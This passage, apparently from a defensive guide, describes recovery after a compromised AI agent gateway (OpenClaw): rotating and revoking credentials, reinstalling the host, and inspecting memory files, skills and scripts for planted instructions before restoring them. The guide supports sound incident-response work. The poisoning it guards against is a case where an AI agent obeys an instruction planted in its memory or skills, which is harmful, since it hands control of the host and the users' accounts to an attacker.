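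She **rotates the credentials** by replacing the gateway's token or password, the secrets on every machine that connects to it, and the logins for the chat services and the model provider. She works from a different computer, since an attacker on the host could read the new keys as she enters them. She also revokes the old keys at each service and looks for copies in places such as the service's startup settings. Stopping the gateway does not disable a stolen key, so if one has clearly leaked, a colleague should revoke it while she is still copying the evidence.

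If the fault was confined to the container and records from outside it show that nothing reached the host, replacing the containers and correcting the setting may be enough. If an attacker's commands ran on the host, she should reinstall the machine, because those commands may have changed OpenClaw itself. Eykholt and colleagues add that on a host where administrator commands need no password, a compromised session could also change passwords and keep control.

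She installs a current version on the new machine and restores the approved configuration from the copy kept elsewhere. She reads the memory files, skills and scripts before restoring any of them, because a planted instruction would otherwise return with the backup. She then runs the full acceptance test on the new gateway, adding an attempt for the route that failed, and reconnects the first channel only after the gateway passes.
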